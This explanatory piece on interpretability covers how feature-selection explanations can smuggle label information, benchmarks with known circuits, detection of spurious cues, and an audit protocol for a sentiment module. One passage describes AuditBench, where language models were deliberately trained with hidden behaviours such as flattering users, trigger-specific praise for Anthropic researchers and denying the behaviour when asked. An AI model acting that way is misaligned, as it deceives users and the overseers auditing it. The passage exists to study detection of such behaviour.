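In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied one such method, L2X, to images of handwritten digits and let it select a single pixel from each. The predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't reveal a digit that reliably. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

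A mask can easily hold such a code. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. A mask on text can carry far more, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 words from a review of 200. That is enough to encode 54 bits, and a verdict of "positive" or "negative" needs only one.

Some of the earlier tests miss this code. If a tester keeps the mask fixed and changes the hidden pixels, the predictor's output stays the same because the predictor never receives those pixels. The outside information enters when the selector chooses the mask. A tester can detect it by keeping the mask fixed and changing the selected pixel's value. If the predictor still gives the same digit, it is responding to the pixel's position.

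### Why joint training favours a code

A lemma by Jethani and colleagues explains this outcome. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with each selected feature, then the optimal selector picks at most one feature for each input.

The proof constructs a code that assigns a different feature to each class. The selector classifies the input and selects the feature assigned to that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the feature's position. The predictions are then perfect, so selecting more features could only increase the penalty. The result holds whether or not the selected feature is relevant to the class.

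The argument also applies to uncertain labels. The selector can use different masks for different probabilities, such as one mask for "90% likely to be a 7" and another for "60% likely". The predictor then needs only a table of the probabilities for each mask. Training may not find the best possible solution, which the lemma describes, but it came close in the experiment with digits.

A related lemma concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. The level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can read the troponin level and show the predictor only the more informative image. The predictor can infer the troponin level from which image it receives, so the explanation omits a test that mattered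 for every patient.

### EVAL-X

Training the evaluator on the same masks doesn't solve the problem. ROAR, an earlier evaluation method, hides the features that an explanation calls unimportant and trains a new predictor on the masked inputs. The new predictor can learn the same code, so an explanation that contains a code still gets a high score.

Jethani and colleagues' method, EVAL-X, trains its evaluator on random masks instead. A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, regardless of the input, so the mask carries no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the evaluator learns the true probability of each label given only the values of the visible features. The tester then gives the evaluator the features the selector chose. Accuracy should collapse if it had depended on the selector encoding the label in its choice of features.

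In practice, EVAL-X has to evaluate masks that rarely or never appeared in its training. With 784 pixels, a random mask keeps 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that keeps one pixel is 28 standard deviations away, so training will never include it. The evaluator may therefore do badly on such a mask because it is off-distribution. Training with masks of many sizes would reduce this problem.

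More seriously, an explanation can contain a code and still score well on EVAL-X. A simplified version of the troponin example has three independent fair bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The label equals x₁ if x₃ is 1 and x₂ otherwise. One explanation always shows x₁. Another shows whichever of x₁ and x₂ supplies the label but hides x₃. A third shows both that bit and x₃.

The table gives the average loss in bits, where lower is better. The first loss column is for a predictor that learned from the same explanations, and the second is for a perfect EVAL-X evaluator.

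| What the explanation shows | Loss of its own predictor | Loss under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Always x₁ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| x₁ if x₃ = 1, otherwise x₂ | 0 | 0.42 |
| x₃, and x₁ or x₂ as above | 0 | 0 |

Given x₁ alone, EVAL-X assigns probability 0.75 to the label that matches it, because x₁ is the relevant bit half the time and matches by chance in half of the remaining cases. The second explanation always shows a bit that matches the label, so its loss is −log₂ 0.75 = 0.42 bits. The first explanation shows a bit that doesn't match the label in a quarter of cases, so its loss is higher, even though it hides nothing about how it chose the bit.

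EVAL-X detects that the second explanation is worse than its own predictor suggests, and it gives the third the best score. But it ranks the second explanation above the first, which contains no code. If a tester allowed only one bit and trained a selector to get the best EVAL-X score, the selector would learn the code.

### Encoding as conditional dependence, and STRIPE-X

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, prove that existing scores, including ROAR and EVAL-X, can fail to rank explanations without a code above those with one. They define encoding by asking whether the choice of features is informative in its own right. Let *v* be a set of features, x_v their values, and E_v a variable that is 1 when the explanation selects exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for some *v*,

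I(y; E_v | x_v) > 0.

Someone who already knows the features' values can learn more about the label from the fact that the explanation selected those features.

In the three-bit example, the label has a 75% chance of being 1 when x₁ is 1. Learning that the second explanation selected x₁ raises this to 100%, so the explanation encodes. The conditional information is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. The first explanation's selection is always the same, so it reveals nothing. The third explanation shows x₃, which fully determines its selection, so the selection adds nothing to the values shown. An explanation that doesn't encode therefore contains every informative input used to produce it.

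The same definition covers the digits. The selector's choice of a certain pixel is almost enough to identify the digit, even though the fact that the pixel is white provides little information about it.

Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that combines EVAL-X with a penalty for this conditional dependence. In the example, the penalty affects only the second explanation. If the penalty is at least 1.3 times the measured 0.31 bits, the second explanation scores lower than the first, as it should.

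The dependence is harder to measure in real data. A tester can estimate it as in conditional probing, by training one model on the values of the selected features and another on those values plus the fact that they were selected. But selectors for long texts may choose a different set of words for almost every input. The models then have few examples of any one set, and the tester may miss a code that a predictor with more data could learn.

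Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations that a language model wrote for a sentiment-analysis task. They prompted the model to produce explanations that don't encode, but STRIPE-X still detected encoding in them.

A model's choice of which words to quote can reveal its verdict without any elaborate code. Suppose a review praises the acting and criticises the plot, and the model first decides that the review is negative overall, then quotes only "tedious plot". A reader will find the verdict obvious from the quotation, but will not see the words that the model weighed against it. The phrase could equally have come from a positive review, but the model would then probably have quoted something else.

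## Testing the tests on models with known inputs

Any of the tests described so far can miss outside information that a component uses, or indicate that it uses some when it uses none. These errors are hard to notice in an ordinary network because nobody knows what information each component uses. Researchers therefore build models in which they know this, and try the tests on those first.

### Positive and negative controls

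A positive control for these tests is a component deliberately built to use information outside its designated input. If a test fails to detect that use, a negative result on another component is weak evidence that the component doesn't use outside information. A negative control is a component that cannot use the outside information, so any positive result on it is a false alarm.

Networks with random weights are a common negative control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The 2025 paper reports a similar experiment in which 300 sentences from film reviews were run through a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. The correlations come from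 running many tests. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 tests of unrelated quantities give about five positive results, and correcting for the number of tests removes them.

A model with random weights is a poor negative control for a test of use, however. If a tail detector has a path from the pixels of a bird's head to its output, changing the head will usually change the output even when the weights are random, so a positive result is correct. A better negative control is a copy of the detector that covers the head with a fixed patch before any other processing, in both training and testing.

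Even this copy may differ from the original in more than the missing connection, because it may learn to read the tail differently without the head. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that a clean negative control is sometimes impossible to build, and suggests estimating the false-alarm rate from how well several imperfect controls agree.

### Planted cues, compiled programs and trained circuits

The simplest way to make a positive control is to plant a cue in the training data, for example by adding a hospital's tag to every X-ray of one class. The tester then has to check that the model learned to use the cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five such correlations in sound recordings, but apparently only four became shortcuts.

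Language models need the same check. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny it when asked. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3 14B did. Only seven passed. A tester who used the other six as positive controls might blame a good test for missing a behaviour that the model barely showed.

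Another approach is to write the computation by hand. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer (the usual design for language models), so the tester knows exactly what each part does. But most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, unlike in any trained network, so a method could work well on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *InterpBench* by training a network to follow a given program. They first match some of the network's parts to the program's variables. During training, they replace the activation of one matched part with its activation on another input, make the same swap in the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. This penalty alone would still let the unmatched parts influence the output, so they also swap activations there and penalise any change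 in the output.

They trained each network until it passed all these checks on held-out data. When they instead replaced activations with averages, only the matched parts mattered again. When they used zeros, some unmatched parts mattered too. Either zero is a poor replacement value, as earlier sections suggest, or the networks do not follow their programs perfectly.

### How accurate the methods are when the answer is known

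InterpBench contains 86 small models, each with a known *circuit*, the set of parts and connections that does the task. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections that don't matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not shown which was better.

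A faster method, which estimates every connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, possibly in part because the benchmark's training left the models with unusually small gradients. A refined version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC. Each model in the benchmark performs only one simple task, so success here may not carry over to large models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) aims to narrow this gap with models that are trained on ordinary language and have internal units designed to be interpretable.

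Researchers have also used known circuits to find a fault in how they score their results. The usual score, *faithfulness*, measures how closely the output matches the intact model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some of a known circuit's parts for others. They then checked whether faithfulness was higher for the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts.

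The results depended heavily on the replacement value. When the known circuit in one InterpBench model was compared with altered ones, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 1.1% of comparisons if the replacements came from other inputs, and in 71.7% if they were zeros. In those misjudged cases, the circuit with the better score gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

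Resampling is safer, but it can still rank the worse of two circuits higher. In pairs of circuits that four automatic methods found in ordinary language models, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness with resampling 13% to 24% of the time, depending on the method. The comparison may also favour resampling, because Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

Language models can now do some of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked what each part did. The best agent chose the correct label out of five for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The agents' written descriptions were weaker, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually proposed sensible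 hypotheses but went wrong when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

### Explanations and a cue nobody knows about

These benchmarks specify which task the method should examine. Auditors often have a harder problem because they don't know which cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with the explanation methods popular at the time.

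They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, one class always came with a planted cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they took images it had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class.

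A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 on one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on all of them.

The study covered three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods draw a heat map of the pixels that seem to matter. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

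For the heat maps, the researchers used images with the tag and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and two random images score near 0.

| Attribution method | Bone age, spurious model | Bone age, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
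| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The attribution maps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it. With plain gradients on dog images, the normal model's map was closer to the ideal map than the spurious model's was. An auditor who saw only the normal model's map would wrongly conclude that the model uses the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

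TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it did not detect the blur. It gave no false alarm on the normal model. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the participants knew about the possible cues. The table shows the median ratings for spurious models.

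| What participants saw | Not told about the cues | Told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants given TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. The explanations lowered the other ratings from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3, which signals doubt, would not reliably keep a faulty model out of use. With influence functions, normal models also got a 3.

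### What newer methods find

Tools that search for cues, instead of relying on a person to notice them in a picture, have since done better. The tool in the 2026 audio study clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on classifiers without shortcuts.

UNMASK, the method that writes candidate patterns as short programs, also found cues that nobody had specified. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which human annotators had also marked mentions of eight demographic groups. Without using those marks, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight groups, missing only "male" and "female". The ten single words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults and revealed none of the groups. But UNMASK cannot find cues that no simple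 program can express, such as writing style.

Hidden behaviours in language models remain harder to find. In AuditBench, an agent questions a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Another tool, which changed activations to make the model more honest, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models produced false confessions. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised success by more than about two percentage points.

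*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with an improved honesty tool, against 42% to 44% without it. These figures come from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which are the easiest to audit. The text-continuation tool had already reached 83% to 87% on these models. All these rates are also generous, because the agent has ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong.

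### Does the rest of the model still carry the answer?

A circuit claim resembles a claim about a designated input, because it implies that nothing outside the circuit matters for the task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turn such claims into statistical tests, including one for whether the circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to do better on a random example, and one for whether the circuit contains connections that matter no more than randomly added ones.

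The *independence test* is the most relevant here. The tester scores the intact model on many examples, then removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model on the same examples. If the circuit did all the relevant computation, the two sets of scores should be independent. The tester measures their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships, then shuffles one set of scores many times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the real value exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the rest of the model still carries information about how well the intact model does.

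Two circuits in models compiled with Tracr passed all three tests, as they should. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, only the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence test. The circuits for the Mary-and-John task and for choosing a year later than a given year failed all three tests. About half of the connections in the year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful.

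A failure doesn't always mean that the circuit is incomplete. If the whole model and the remainder both score higher on common names than on rare ones, their scores will be related even if the remainder can't distinguish the right name from the wrong one. A pass is also weak evidence by itself, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no dependence, and a test with few examples can easily miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real dependence. A tester could measure this with a compiled model by leaving one necessary connection out of the claimed circuit and counting how often the test detects the omission.

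### How much a null result shows

Suppose a tester changes the outside information in *n* independent trials and the output never changes. If such changes alter the output in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no alteration is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

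The trials must be independent. Trying 30 names on each of 10 reviews gives 300 results but covers only 10 reviews, so the upper limit on the share of affected reviews is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

The calculation also assumes that the test detects every change. If positive controls show that it detects only 60% of them, the limit for 300 trials rises from 0.99% to about 1.7%. The same arithmetic applies to the controls. If a test detects all 20 planted leaks, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it detects more than 86% of leaks like those.

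Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of input that the tester sampled. Suppose a component ignores every author's name except one, which appears in one review in 100,000. A random sample of 300 reviews has a 0.3% chance of including that name, so the test will almost certainly find nothing. The limit of 1% is still correct, since the true rate is 0.001%, but someone who knows the name can trigger the effect every time.

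AuditBench includes a trigger of this kind. In one of its behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and tools that read or changed activations did not help. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the *user's* side of conversations. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to try. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

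### A protocol for a sentiment module

Suppose a shop passes each review, with its author's name at the top, through a language model. A sentiment module turns the activations at the last token into a score from 0 to 1. The score should depend only on the review text, but the shop suspects the author's name affects it. The component under test is the language model plus the module, the designated input is the review text, and the outside information is the name.

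Before testing, the auditor defines use of a name as a repeatable change of more than 0.01 in the score when one name from the site replaces another. Identical runs differ by less than 0.0001, so rounding can't explain such a change. The auditor also trains four copies of the system. The first gives a large bonus to a group of common names, the second gives the same group a bonus of 0.05, and the third responds to a single rare name. The fourth, the negative control, replaces every name with "Author" before any other processing.

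| Step | Test | Control | Result that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace all the code from the name to the score | A path in the leaky copies, none in the negative control | No path: the system cannot use the name |
| 2 | Swap names in 3,000 different reviews | Changes in both copies with common-name leaks, none in the negative control | A change above 0.01: the system uses the name |
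| 3 | Probe the last token's activations for the name, given the text | Names shuffled among reviews with similar text | None, because presence is not use |
| 4 | Try every name on the site on five ambiguous reviews | Detection of the rare name in the third copy | A change above 0.01: the system uses the name |
| 5 | Repeat any change with other names of the same length in tokens | The original name on new reviews | The same change with any name of that length: the system uses the length, not the identity |
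| 6 | Patch between runs with the same text to find the route, block it and repeat steps 1, 2 and 4 | Patching between identical runs | No path left: the repaired system cannot use the name |
| 7 | Edit clues to the author inside the review text | Edits of similar size to other words | A change: the system violates a content restriction |

If a control fails, the auditor repairs the test before interpreting its result.

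Suppose the trace shows a path, because the language model reads the name before the review, and none of the 3,000 swaps changes the score by more than 0.004. The auditor can then say that ordinary swaps change the score by more than that in less than about 0.1% of reviews. But the probe identifies many authors far better than it could from the text alone, which justifies the extra work of step 4.

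Step 4 tests each of the site's 8,000 names in five reviews, which takes 40,000 runs. It uses ambiguous reviews because a name is most likely to matter when the text doesn't clearly determine the score. The name "Brightwell" raises the score from about 0.5 to 0.95 in all five reviews and in 20 new ones. Other names of the same length have no effect. The verdict changes to "uses the name".

The shop then finds that Brightwell was a staff account whose five-star sample reviews had stayed in the training data. The name appears at the top of two in every 100,000 reviews. If step 2 drew both its reviews and its replacement names at random from the site's reviews, it had about an 11% chance of including Brightwell.

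Patching shows that the name's influence travels through several attention heads, so blocking one might leave others open. The engineers instead replace every name with "Author" before the language model reads the page, and retrain the system without the staff reviews. A new trace shows no path from the name field, which rules out that channel for every name, including names nobody has tried.

Step 7 can still change the verdict on content. If a customer signs a review "Dr Patel" and removing the title lowers the score, the system is responding to a clue about the author inside its designated input. The shop then has to decide whether its rule covers only the name field or anything that reveals who wrote the review.
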